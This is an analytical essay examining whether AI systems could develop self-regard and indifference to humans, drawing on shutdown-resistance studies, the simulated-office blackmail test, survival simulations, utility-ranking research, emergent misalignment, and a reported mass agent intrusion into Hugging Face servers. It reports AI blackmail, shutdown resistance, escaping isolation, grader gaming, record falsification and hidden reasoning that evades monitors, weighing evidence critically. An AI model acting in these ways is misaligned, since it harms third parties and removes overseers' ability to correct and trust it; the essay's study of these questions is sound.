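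Yudkowsky and Soares reply, in *Humans evolved to be selfish, aggressive, and greedy* from If Anyone Builds It, that an AI can secure resources without any human-like drive. The coffee-fetching robot mentioned earlier would avoid a truck while crossing the street without feeling fear. An AI could likewise accumulate matter and energy without greed, and this would be just as dangerous for people who needed them.

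This is a good answer to the claim that only evolved creatures would seek resources, but it does not explain where self-regard would come from, because the robot protects itself only to deliver the coffee. The example also does not show that the robot would resist its owner. The truck would prevent a delivery the owner still wanted, but an owner who switches the robot off may have changed their mind about the coffee.

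Boudry uses this kind of distinction to reject instrumental convergence in his essay for Human Progress. He argues that evolved creatures have goals that persist across situations, but a chess program does not resist being switched off just before checkmate. He says developers should give an AI goals that apply only while it is running and are always subject to new instructions. They might also set its reward to zero if it resisted shutdown.

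Zero reward would not be enough to deter an AI from resisting shutdown. Suppose the AI gets 1 for finishing its task and 0 if people shut it down first. If people detect resistance with probability *d*, and undetected resistance lets the AI finish, resisting is worth 1 − *d* on average, which is more than 0 unless detection is certain. The reward for accepting shutdown would have to exceed 1 − *d*, but a reward above 1 would give the AI a reason to get itself shut down.

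A goal that ended when the owner withdrew the instruction would avoid this problem. But developers train a language model rather than writing its goals in line by line, and then try to find out what it has learned. Boudry describes a goal that would be safe but does not show that training would produce it.

Heylighen objects to instrumental convergence for a different reason, arguing that no AI could calculate the consequences of all its possible actions. Even in chess, about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns give some 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences. But chess programs beat the best human players without examining them all. Similarly, an AI would not need to calculate every consequence to work out that it could not finish a job while switched off.

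### Training on long tasks

Heylighen describes reinforcement learning as a form of selection that strengthens successful responses and weakens unsuccessful ones. If success means a user likes the answer, this process should make an AI eager to please. Longer tasks may also reward other traits.

Suppose a task has 100 steps, and at each step the agent has a 1% chance of being stopped for good by something such as an expired password or an exhausted budget. The agent will finish 37% of the time. If it learns to prevent half of these interruptions, it will finish 61% of the time. On a task with one step, the same skill would raise its success rate only from 99% to 99.5%. Longer tasks therefore give training more opportunity to reinforce self-protection. If the interruptions included people trying to switch the agent off, training could also reinforce resistance to them, unless the developers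 penalised it.

At this stage, the agent still protects itself only as a means to other goals. To have self-regard, it would have to treat self-protection as an end, much as people want food because they are hungry, not because they have calculated its effect on their descendants. Hendrycks notes that earlier accounts of AI risk often assumed a training flaw would cause this shift, and he considers such mechanisms fragile. Hunger shows that a selection process can turn a means into an end, but not that training on long tasks usually will.

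Boudry doubts that a language model has any self to serve. He argues that a deployed model has no stake in whether its deceptions succeed, because its propagation doesn't depend on them. But an agent can keep a drive after the process that produced the drive has stopped. A neutered cat can't reproduce, but it still runs away from cars. If training instilled in an AI a tendency to protect itself, the AI could likewise keep that tendency after training ended.

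What such an AI protected would depend on what its training rewarded. If training scored each task separately, the AI would have reason to keep the current run going but not to care what happened afterwards. It might readily hand the task to another copy that was more likely to finish it. The AI would be more likely to want to preserve itself for years if its tasks lasted for years, or if training carried rewards over from one task to the next.

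### Imitation of human text

LeCun is right that language models did not evolve by natural selection, but they learn from text written by people who did. *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026) compares this text to "genetic memory" because it gives AI agents access to strategies that humans developed over millennia. In its simulations, agents without behavioural instructions fought when they had to compete for survival. Attacks made up 9 to 14% of their actions even under moderate pressure. The attacks stopped when the agents competed for mates instead.

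Heylighen agrees that language models absorb human values from text, but he calls the results "acquired preferences", which have no bodily need behind them. He finds this mostly reassuring, because a model completing the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will almost certainly condemn the killing, as most authors would. He also thinks the training texts are highly unlikely to include plans for murder or theft. This seems too optimistic, because crime novels and histories of coups contain many such plans, and an AI that can imitate a decent person can also imitate a murderer.

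Boudry regards apparent self-preservation in today's models as role-play. In one simulated office, Anthropic's model Claude threatened to reveal an executive's affair unless he cancelled its replacement. Boudry argues that the scenario practically invited blackmail, and that the same model would have written romance if placed in a romance novel. He still would not give today's agents unrestricted access to people's emails and bank accounts. A blackmail message can do as much harm whether the AI is playing a part or wants to survive. The distinction matters more for prediction, because self-preservation should persist across settings if it is a final goal but vary with them if it is a role.

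If imitation did produce real self-regard, it would probably resemble the human kind. People have one body and no backup, so an AI that learned their fear of death might fear the deletion of its running copy even if other copies remained. But most people also care about others and write about it, so imitation is a more plausible source of self-regard than of psychopathy. An AI trained on human text would become psychopathic only if something removed that concern for others or made the AI imitate people who lacked it.

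### Deliberate design

Developers could also build self-regard into an AI on purpose. The best-known proposal is the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's Third Law of Robotics, which requires a robot to protect its own existence. Boudry rejects this law because he thinks an AI should be indifferent to being shut down by authorised people. His model of perfect domestication is Douglas Adams's fictional cow that wants to be eaten and recommends cuts of its own meat to diners.

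Some people might want an AI with drives of its own. Heylighen suggests that researchers could simulate self-maintaining systems to study how such drives arise, although he thinks nobody is yet ready to build one as complex as an organism. A military developer might want machines that fight hard to survive. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos has imagined a "Robotic Park" in which millions of robots fight for control of a factory and the winners get to reproduce. Boudry and Friederich use this as an example of the truly Darwinian contest they think would be dangerous.

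An AI's design could lead it to care about a single copy of itself, its lineage or neither, depending on what the designers specified and whether training achieved it. Self-regard produced this way need not come with indifference to humans. Asimov's Third Law requires robots to protect themselves, but he ranked it below the duties to protect people and obey their orders, so his robots would have to sacrifice themselves when necessary to fulfil those duties. Boudry argues that even hostile states would not want an AI that put its own aims above theirs. They might order killer robots, but not ones that would kill their makers for getting in the way.

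## Do present AI systems show self-regard or contempt for humans?

In experiments, AI models have blackmailed people, avoided shutdown, killed rivals for food and rated their own wellbeing above that of many humans. Few of these results show that a model values itself for its own sake, because each has at least one other explanation. The model may be protecting itself only to finish a task, playing a role the scenario suggests, or doing whatever it expects will raise its test score.

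Researchers can sometimes tell these explanations apart by changing details of a test, such as whether a successor would continue the model's task, what the AI in the story is called, or what the model is told the grader rewards.

### Blackmail in a simulated office

The blackmail that Boudry regards as role-play comes from a test that Anthropic published in 2025. Thorstad (2026) explains in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that Claude 4 learned from fictional emails about the supervisor's affair and its own planned shutdown. In *Teaching Claude why*, a summary of its later work, Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 used blackmail up to 96% of the time. Models from other developers also used blackmail in such tests. Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) note in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* that models did so even when they acknowledged the ethical rules they were breaking.

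In many versions of the test, the model also had an assigned goal that its replacement would not pursue, so blackmail could have been a means to that goal. Lynch and colleagues therefore tried a version in which the replacement would share the model's goal, and models still used blackmail. This is the study's best evidence for final self-regard, because the replacement would have carried on the work. It doesn't rule out role-play, since the models may have resisted because that fits a story about an AI facing replacement, even when the replacement shares its goal.

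Lynch and colleagues also sorted the runs by what Claude Opus 4 wrote about its situation. The model blackmailed in about 55% of the runs where it said the scenario was real, and in about 7% of those where it said it was in a test. If it had only been playing along with an obvious fiction, one would expect more blackmail in the runs it called tests. But a model that suspects a test may behave well to pass it.

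Anthropic's researchers now favour an explanation close to role-play. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations and did not prepare the model to act as an agent with tools. The researchers think that, in the office scenario, the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about AIs from its early training text, including science fiction. They found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the story had a randomly chosen name instead of "Claude". A model that cared about itself should protect itself at least as strongly under its own name. However, this comparison used a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, so it is weaker evidence about self-preservation than about misbehaviour in general.

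Sornette and colleagues think the model has learned how people bargain. In their view, blackmail combines authority with market exchange, because one party can impose terms and offers its silence in return for something. They place it on a continuum with ultimatums, unequal treaties and contracts offered by monopolies, all of which are common in the texts that models learn from. They therefore call it a mistake to treat a model's blackmail as a pathology. Their account explains where a model could have learned the tactic, but it is compatible with self-regard, because people who blackmail others usually want something for themselves.

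The scenario was also meant to be dramatic. The software developer Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment-science team who said the point was to give policymakers "results that are visceral enough to land with people". Such a test can show that a behaviour is possible, but the 96% figure is a poor guide to how often the behaviour would happen in an ordinary office.

### Resistance to shutdown

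Schlatter and colleagues (2026) used a less dramatic scenario to test 13 models, in what Thorstad considers the most comprehensive study of its kind. The models' only task was to solve a list of math problems, running a command whenever they wanted the next one. Partway through, they learned that the next use of the command would trigger a script that shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95% of runs.

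When the models were explicitly told to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when told to comply even if this interfered with its task. Its rate fell to 2% when it was told that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda, two researchers at Google DeepMind, then changed the wording again. They told three leading models that complying meant continuing to ask for the next problem, and the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when the stated reason for the shutdown was that the models were about to be wiped and replaced by a more capable system.

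That last result is hard to reconcile with strong self-regard. A self-regarding model should resist harder when it is told it will be deleted. But a model that is trying to finish its problems, or is unsure which of two instructions to follow, can treat the explanation as a reason to stop. A model might still have a weaker form of self-regard, in which it values its survival but gives more weight to obedience.

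Thorstad accepts that some models resist shutdown in some situations, and that some future models probably will too unless developers intervene. He disputes that they would therefore resist when their actions were about to cause an existential catastrophe. Schlatter and colleagues tested only one task, in which no significant harm was at stake, and most of the resistance that persisted despite a clear instruction came from a single model. These criticisms are fair, but they would be hard to answer with better experiments. Nobody can test a model during a real catastrophe, and a simulated one would face the same objection as the simulated office, that the model was acting out a story.

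### Competing for food

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) tests language models in a version of Sugarscape, a simulation in which agents compete for food on a grid. An agent uses two units of energy to move and one to stay still, and it dies if it runs out. It can also share energy, reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take what the neighbour has. The instructions explained these rules but did not tell the agents to survive.

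In the harshest version, two agents started side by side with 20 units each and no food on the grid. Masumori and Ikegami ran this with the standard instructions and again with an extra sentence telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game. In a separate experiment, they told a single agent to fetch treasure beyond a strip of poison and warned it that stepping on the poison would soon kill it. The table gives the percentage of trials in which each model attacked, and in which it followed the order to fetch the treasure.

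| Model | Attacked, standard instructions | Attacked, told it was a game | Went for the treasure despite the poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83 | 17 | 33 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 33 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 0 | 83 |

Masumori and Ikegami regard this as evidence of "genuine survival instincts" that the models learned from human writing. But we would expect an agent that valued its own survival to kill for food and avoid the poison, and only GPT-4o usually did both. Gemini 2.5 Pro killed its neighbour in half the trials but always walked into the poison when ordered to. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually avoided the poison, but with the standard instructions it never attacked and gave energy away in 83% of trials. These models seem to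 have reacted to each situation separately, without a stable preference for staying alive.

Avoiding the poison may not be a sign of self-regard either. An agent that cared only about the task would have had no reason to set out if it expected to die before reaching the treasure. When there was a safe path, all the models except GPT-4o-mini followed the order every time.

GPT-4o attacked much less often when an added sentence said it was in a game, which Masumori and Ikegami take as a sign that its aggression elsewhere was real. Role-play would explain the drop equally well, since the sentence also changed the kind of story the model was in. The sample also appears small. All the percentages are multiples of one sixth, which suggests six trials per condition, so GPT-4o probably went from five attacks to one. If the added sentence had no effect, a difference at least that large in either direction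 would still occur about 8% of the time.

The paper concludes that larger models are more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked. All eight models are now far less capable than the best models, and the results show no trend that could be extended to their successors.

A version of the simulation with plenty of food and a limit of 60 agents bears on the APPETITE premise. Agents running on GPT-4.1-mini largely stopped moving once they had enough energy and could no longer reproduce, while those running on GPT-4o kept exploring. Neither model had instructions about how much to want. GPT-4.1-mini behaved as if its preferences were satiable, at least in a world where extra food had no use.

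### Ranking its own wellbeing against people's

Researchers can also ask models what they prefer, rather than watch what they do under threat. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) made 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They used these choices to estimate how much each model valued every outcome (its utility), much as one can rate chess players from their wins and losses. Larger models had more consistent preferences. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes produced circular preferences like those of Omohundro's traveller.

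To compare the value of different lives, they fitted a curve for each individual or group:

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*,

where *N* is the amount of the good, such as years of healthy life, and *a* and *b* are numbers that make the curve fit the model's choices. Setting two curves equal gives an exchange rate. On this measure, OpenAI's GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some humans. It also traded roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

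An exchange rate of this kind can depend on the amounts involved. Suppose the curve for the AI's own wellbeing is ln *N* + 2 and the curve for a person's is 2 ln *N*. The AI then values one year for itself as much as about 2.7 years for the person, but ten years for itself only as much as 8.6 years for the person. It favors itself in the first comparison and the person in the second.

The choices were also hypothetical and carried no risk for the models. Mazeika and colleagues did find that the largest models named their highest-rated option more than 60% of the time when answering open questions in their own words. The ratings therefore predict what a model will say in a different format, but this finding doesn't show whether they predict what it would do to a person to benefit itself.

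This is still the most direct evidence that a model gives weight to its own welfare, because there was no task or threat to explain the preference. But it is evidence of partiality rather than psychopathy, since GPT-4o gave people less weight than itself, while the SELF-REGARD premise requires an AI that gives them none. If its stated preferences guided its actions, GPT-4o would be more like an egotistical person than like the agent in the argument.

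In the same study, models moderately favoured outcomes that gave an AI non-coercive power. Some also favoured outcomes in which AIs similar to themselves spread, which is closer to concern for a lineage than for a single copy. But the more capable a model was, the more it tended to reject outcomes that gave an AI power through physical force, though a few capable models were exceptions. An AI that wanted what people have and would take it by force should show the opposite tendency, unless it had learned to conceal its preferences.

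### Sharing less after more thought

Li and Shirado, at Carnegie Mellon University, used a public goods game to study selfishness in 2025. Each player starts with 100 points and either keeps them or puts them all into a pool, which is doubled and divided equally among everyone. In a group of four, a player who contributes 100 points gets only 50 back, so each player always ends up with more by keeping them. Yet each player ends up with 200 points if everyone contributes and only 100 if nobody does. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which answers directly, contributed 96% of the time, while the company's o1 model, which reasons step by step first, contributed 20%.

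The reasoning model made the choice that economics textbooks recommend to a selfish player in a single round. That does not make the model selfish, because points have no value to it outside the game, and a model that reads "player" and "points" can reasonably infer that its task is to collect as many points as it can. The study shows that step-by-step reasoning can make a model better at pursuing a score at others' expense. This could still be a problem for someone who uses such a model to negotiate or manage shared resources.

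### Contempt, or a villain's lines

The best-known examples of apparent contempt come from models that researchers had altered. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The training data did not mention humans' place in the world. About 20% of the altered model's answers to a selected set of unrelated questions were harmful or hostile, and some included the claim that AIs should enslave humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

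In a control experiment, the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, a class on computer security. The code was the same, but the hostile answers did not appear. The difference apparently came from the kind of character who would write such code. A character that secretly harms the user in one way is likely to be bad in other ways, and the model from the main experiment also admired Nazi leaders and gave people dangerous advice. This behavior is closer to malice than to the indifference of a psychopathic AI, and contempt for humans was only one of several unpleasant opinions the model expressed.

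Crable's *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?* describes related work by Roshni Lulla, a doctoral student in psychology at the University of Southern California. Lulla says that giving a model a few wrong answers to trivia questions can make it hostile. After one model was given Paris as the capital of Germany, it made racist remarks and talked about killing humans. Lulla studies how easily models take on the "Dark Triad" of psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism. They did so with little prompting and often went further than she had asked. Strongly pro-social prompts had less effect and only made the models neutral.

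A model that plays a psychopath on request is role-playing. The difference in effect between dark and kind prompts is more interesting. Models may imitate villains more easily than saints, or released models may already be so polite that asking them to be kind changes little. Crable's article contains no figures that would help decide between these explanations.

Crable also suggests that AI agents are sociopathic by nature because they feel nothing. She adds that human sociopaths fear consequences to themselves, while an AI has no pain or fear of death to restrain it. If she is right, present systems lack self-regard as well as empathy, so they don't have the motive that the argument attributes to a psychopathic AI.

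### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents gained access without permission to the servers of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on a test of hacking skills, and some of the tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reconstructs what followed. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

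The agents were trying to get a passing score. They had already worked out how to produce the expected answers, but they believed the grader would also check whether they had obtained them in the intended way. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the grader worked, and only secondarily to steal solutions. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the answers the agents already had would have passed.

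This behaviour fits the pursuit of a test score much better than self-regard. Many agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing but would give the others useful information. Some crashed or ended their own runs as a result. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), the agent that set up the main message board handed its work to a successor with more resources when its own computing budget ran low. An agent that cared mainly about its own running copy would have had little reason to run such experiments or hand over its work.

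The sacrifices do not prove generosity. Some agents acted as recruiters and looked for others that had almost used up their budgets. One recruiter argued that its target had already lost any chance of a valid score, so it would lose nothing by helping. An agent in that position had no score left to lose in the experiment. But Wijk and colleagues also found a general inclination to help "peers". That inclination matters for human safety whatever its source, because it led hundreds of agents to act together although each had little to gain.

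The agents' attitude to outsiders was closer to the indifference the argument describes. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but still joined. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly took part. At least one agent judged the activity malicious and refused. The agents' written reasoning shows little sign of contempt or rivalry, and they targeted Hugging Face only because it might hold information they wanted. At least a fifth of the agents showed interest in falsifying records of their actions, but in the cases the investigators saw, they wanted to deceive the automated grader, not people.

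The incident therefore supports the part of the argument that does not depend on selfishness. A narrow goal led agents to seek access that belonged to someone else, and they rarely stopped when they recognized the ethical problem. It is much weaker evidence about whether such agents would disempower humanity, since their only goal was to pass a test.

The investigation also had limits. The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and had about 1,300 very long transcripts to analyse, so they relied heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable. They could not run the main model involved. OpenAI and METR had agreed to leave out how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Both questions would need answers before anyone could find out what goals such a model has when it is not being tested.

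The attack was unusually large, but similar incidents have occurred elsewhere. The Decoder reports that, according to METR, agents at Anthropic have also escaped from test environments to cheat on tasks, and that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. In July 2026, Anthropic published four case studies in which leading models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels used to monitor AI, and coached whistleblowers. Self-interest hardly explains the coaching. A model that helps a whistleblower against its operator's wishes may disobey because it gives too much weight to other people's interests.

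### How far does training remove the behaviour?

According to *Teaching Claude why*, no Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in the office test. Kutasov and colleagues tried several methods on older models and measured how often, on average, the models misbehaved in three scenarios that tempted them to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resisted a similar temptation. This lowered the rate only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the assistant's ethical reasons for refusing, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI faced no temptation and only advised users about their own ethical dilemmas, produced the same improvement. In another experiment, documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement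 of how the model should think and behave), combined with stories about admirable AIs, reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%.

Training on advice about other people's dilemmas would be unlikely to remove a deep-seated wish to survive. The result makes more sense if the blackmail came from a poor idea of how an AI in Claude's position behaves, which better examples could correct. Still, the training might have left some wish to survive and added a stronger reason not to act on it. Claude would then behave as if the wish were gone until it faced a situation where that reason did not apply.

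The perfect scores are weaker evidence than they seem. Kutasov and colleagues report that Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios much like the test. Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever blackmailed, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. The later models did not have that training, but their training data may have included descriptions of the test, so the researchers ran their experiments on models that predated its publication. A perfect score also cannot rule out rare failures. A model that misbehaved 1% of the time would have about a 5% chance of a perfect score over 300 trials, yet it would misbehave about 10,000 times in a million such situations.

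Lindsey (2026), who works at the same company, is less hopeful. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, he writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also mentions that Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up unauthorized actions. Kutasov and colleagues agree that narrow training can fail to generalize. Their results show that some methods carry over to new situations, but they don't show that developers can predict how far.

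Google has reported mixed results for Gemini 4 Argon, one of its 2026 models. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that the model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it. A self-regarding AI would have a motive to weaken the people and systems that could shut it down, so this result counts against self-regard, provided that the model did not recognise the tests. In rare cases during training, the model did try to game its grading. The agents in the Hugging Face attack acted on the same motive on a far larger scale.

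Dragan and Popa also describe an accident that affects how much can be concluded from a model's stated reasons. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model had become much more honest.

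Most judgements about motive, including METR's account of why the agents attacked Hugging Face, depend on reasoning of this kind. Such reasoning may become less informative even without such accidents. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. His team is therefore working on ways to detect misbehaviour from a model's internal activity. These methods might also reveal a concern for itself that the model never expressed in writing.

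## Would seeing humans as inferiors remove every restraint?

A low opinion of humans would make almost no difference to a psychopathic AI. An agent with a conscience might use the belief that people are inferior to excuse acts it would otherwise refuse, but a psychopathic AI does not need an excuse. Only its own interests could restrain it, so any restraint would depend on whether people can help or hurt it.

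### Three separate claims

The idea that an AI would treat humans badly because they are inferior combines three claims:

- The AI is more capable than humans.
- It judges that humans matter less than it does.
- It may therefore use humans or push them aside.

None of these follows from the one before. Adults are far more capable than newborn babies, but hardly any parents conclude that their baby matters less. People also rank dogs below themselves without concluding that they may treat dogs however they like.

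The answer also depends on how much less humans matter to the AI. Suppose an AI wants the site of a town with 10,000 residents. Taking it would raise the AI's own welfare by 50 units and lower each resident's by one. If the AI gives a person's welfare a hundredth of the weight it gives its own, the residents' combined loss counts as 100 units, which is more than the AI would gain, so it leaves the town alone. It takes the site only if the weight is below one two-hundredth. An AI could therefore think very little of people and still spare them. A psychopathic AI gives their welfare no weight at all, even if it has never considered whether they are inferior.

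The word "may" in the last claim also doesn't fit a psychopathic AI, because only an agent with scruples considers what it is permitted to do. The altered models that said AIs should enslave humans were expressing an opinion that an indifferent agent doesn't need.

### Gorillas, ants and pigs

The computer scientist Stuart Russell compares humanity's position to that of gorillas. In a passage quoted in *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024), he points out that the gorillas' ancestors accidentally gave rise to the lineage that led to humans, and that gorillas now have only the future that people allow them. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), he adds that people have already wiped out many other species.

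People harmed gorillas mainly for gain rather than out of contempt, by clearing forests for farms and mines and by hunting them for meat. People have also protected them, and the number of mountain gorillas has risen from a few hundred in the 1980s to more than 1,000. The comparison shows that a weaker species can end up depending on what a stronger one wants, but it isn't evidence of what an AI would want.

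In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith calls a similar argument about chimpanzees "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. A single human without tools or education might fare worse in the wild than a chimpanzee, so human dominance may owe as much to culture and technology as to intelligence. Carlsmith's most important objection is that people can control much of how they build AI, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution.

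Ants on a building site are a better example of indifference. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, writes that a superintelligence might wipe out a city with no more hesitation than people have about destroying an anthill to build a motorway. The builders want the road and gain nothing from the ants' deaths. Eden also suggests that superior beings may become more indifferent as the gap in intelligence widens. Human behaviour does not fit this pattern well, since people keep pigs in cramped cages but pamper hamsters, which are less intelligent than pigs.

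In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer separates ability from attitude through imaginary memoirs by humans who serve ants. In one, they colonise other planets to protect the ants on Earth from every conceivable danger. In another, they breed anteaters and release them beside ant colonies, because they get so much satisfaction from killing anteaters that threaten ants. Some ants die as a result, though nobody despises them or is indifferent to them. Conitzer acknowledges that the analogy is imperfect in one respect, because humans are building AI, while ants did not build humans.

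People harm livestock because they gain from it and are indifferent to the animals. Eden says people farm pigs because they like bacon, not because they want to enslave the species. He also cites the sea mink, which died out because hunters wanted the animals, though nobody set out to exterminate them. The pigs' fate resembles disempowerment, because the species survives in huge numbers but has no control over its future. An AI would have a reason to keep people this way only if they were useful to it. Many countries also have laws against cruelty to farm animals, because some people care about the animals. A lone psychopathic AI would have no peers who cared about humans, but a population of AIs with different characters might include some that did.

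In a 2024 essay, Carlsmith recalls two documentaries about people and wild animals. In one, a filmmaker visits an octopus almost every day until she trusts him enough to sit on his chest. In the other, a bear kills and eats Timothy Treadwell, an activist who had spent thirteen summers among grizzlies and said he loved them. The film's director, Werner Herzog, saw only indifference and a half-bored interest in food in the bears' faces. Carlsmith warns against picturing AIs as blank in this way, because they would understand people very well. But that understanding would not protect anyone from an AI as indifferent as the bear.

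### Conquest and its excuses

Contempt played a larger part in colonial conquest. In 1550, the Spanish king Charles V had scholars debate at Valladolid whether the wars against the peoples of the Americas were just. As Barrios Solano recounts, Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda argued that these peoples were barbarous, so Spaniards did not have to treat them as equals. The friar Bartolomé de las Casas replied that they were fully human and as rational as the Spaniards.

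Spanish forces had conquered the Aztec and Inca empires for gold, land and labour well before the debate, so Sepúlveda's argument cannot explain why those wars began. He offered a justification to a government that was uneasy about them and was deciding whether to permit more. Las Casas defended the weaker side even though he belonged to the stronger one, but he did not stop the colonisation.

Colonial history is thus a warning about agents that have some conscience. An AI that cared about people might persuade itself that they mattered too little to count, as Sepúlveda tried to persuade the Spanish court. The Spaniards, however, had better weapons and more resistance to the diseases they brought, not greater intelligence. An AI might be right to believe that it was more capable than humans, but it would still need a further argument to conclude that they mattered less.

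### Hume's weak creatures

*The technology of liberalism* quotes Carlsmith's view that only hard power and ethics make boundaries hold in Yudkowsky's picture of the future. In *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), the Scottish philosopher David Hume considered what would be left if one side had all the power.

Hume argued that justice, by which he chiefly meant respect for property and promises, exists only because it is useful. If everyone could have anything they wanted without effort, nobody would need property. After a shipwreck, people may take whatever will save them, no matter who owns it. Justice is useful in the ordinary conditions between these extremes, where goods are limited but people can get more by working and keeping the peace.

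Hume then imagined a rational species that lived among humans but was so weak in body and mind that it could never resist them or make them feel its resentment. Humans would have to treat these creatures gently, out of humanity, but would owe them no justice. Hume wrote that human "permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions," and that the creatures would have to hand over whatever people wanted.

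Hume thought compassion would still restrain us even if we were completely superior to other creatures. A psychopathic AI has no compassion, and the creatures Hume describes cannot resist. The earlier condition for a takeover therefore depends only on whether the spoils are worth more to the AI than its best peaceful alternative. The AI would spare the creatures only if it gained at least as much by leaving them alone.

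Hume thought people's relation to animals was plainly of this kind. He also wrote that Europeans' superiority over the native peoples of the Americas had "tempted us to imagine" the same relation there, and that Europeans then threw off the restraints of humanity as well as justice. His wording suggests that they misjudged how unequal the two sides were. It also implies that believing oneself superior can weaken compassion, which is a danger only if an agent has compassion to begin with.

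Hume's last example is women. He thought that men acting together were strong enough to keep women in something like slavery, but that women were commonly able to break up this alliance and share in the men's rights. Weak creatures may therefore have some protection if the strong do not all act as one. Humans facing many AIs might win some of them over, but they could not divide a single AI.

### Morality as a bargain

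Some philosophers base all or most of morality on mutual advantage. In their view, moral rules are terms that self-interested people would accept because each does better when everyone keeps them. A psychopathic AI could accept this kind of morality, which does not require concern for others. But it would have no reason to follow the rules with people who could neither help nor harm it.

Hobbes drew this conclusion himself. He thought people need a common ruler because they are roughly equal in strength. If any man had had irresistible power, he wrote, there would have been no reason for that man not to rule by it. Hobbes used this to explain God's right to rule, but his reasoning would apply equally well to a machine with such power.

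The philosopher David Gauthier developed a modern version in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He argued that it is rational to become the kind of person who keeps fair bargains, even when cheating would bring a greater benefit, because others who can recognise this disposition will then cooperate. Gauthier accepted that this kind of morality covers only those who can contribute to a mutual benefit, and so excludes animals and people with severe congenital disabilities. Many critics consider this a decisive objection. If an AI became capable enough to need nothing from anyone, the theory would exclude all of humanity too.

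Even if humans are much less capable than the AI, it may still have reason to restrain itself, because they may be able to offer it something useful or do serious damage. That reason disappears only when they can do neither.

Other theories base moral claims on the victim's own traits. Immanuel Kant held that rational beings have a dignity that makes it wrong to use them merely as means. Hume's creatures are rational, so on Kant's view they would have a full claim to justice, however weak they were. Jeremy Bentham thought moral concern should depend on whether a being can suffer, which extends it to pigs and gorillas as well. On either view, an AI would not owe people less as it became more powerful.

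Some of these theories allow that humans might matter less than an AI. A utilitarian adds up welfare, so if an AI could experience far more happiness than any person, its interests might outweigh those of many people. A Kantian would say that every rational being has the same dignity, so greater intelligence gives a being no extra moral standing. Neither theory permits an agent to ignore people altogether, but a psychopathic AI would do so anyway, unless understanding such a theory could make it care.

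### Would a superintelligence recognise moral reasons?

The usual reply to this hope is the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's claim that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". He used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. He allowed for a few exceptions, since a very simple system might not be able to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

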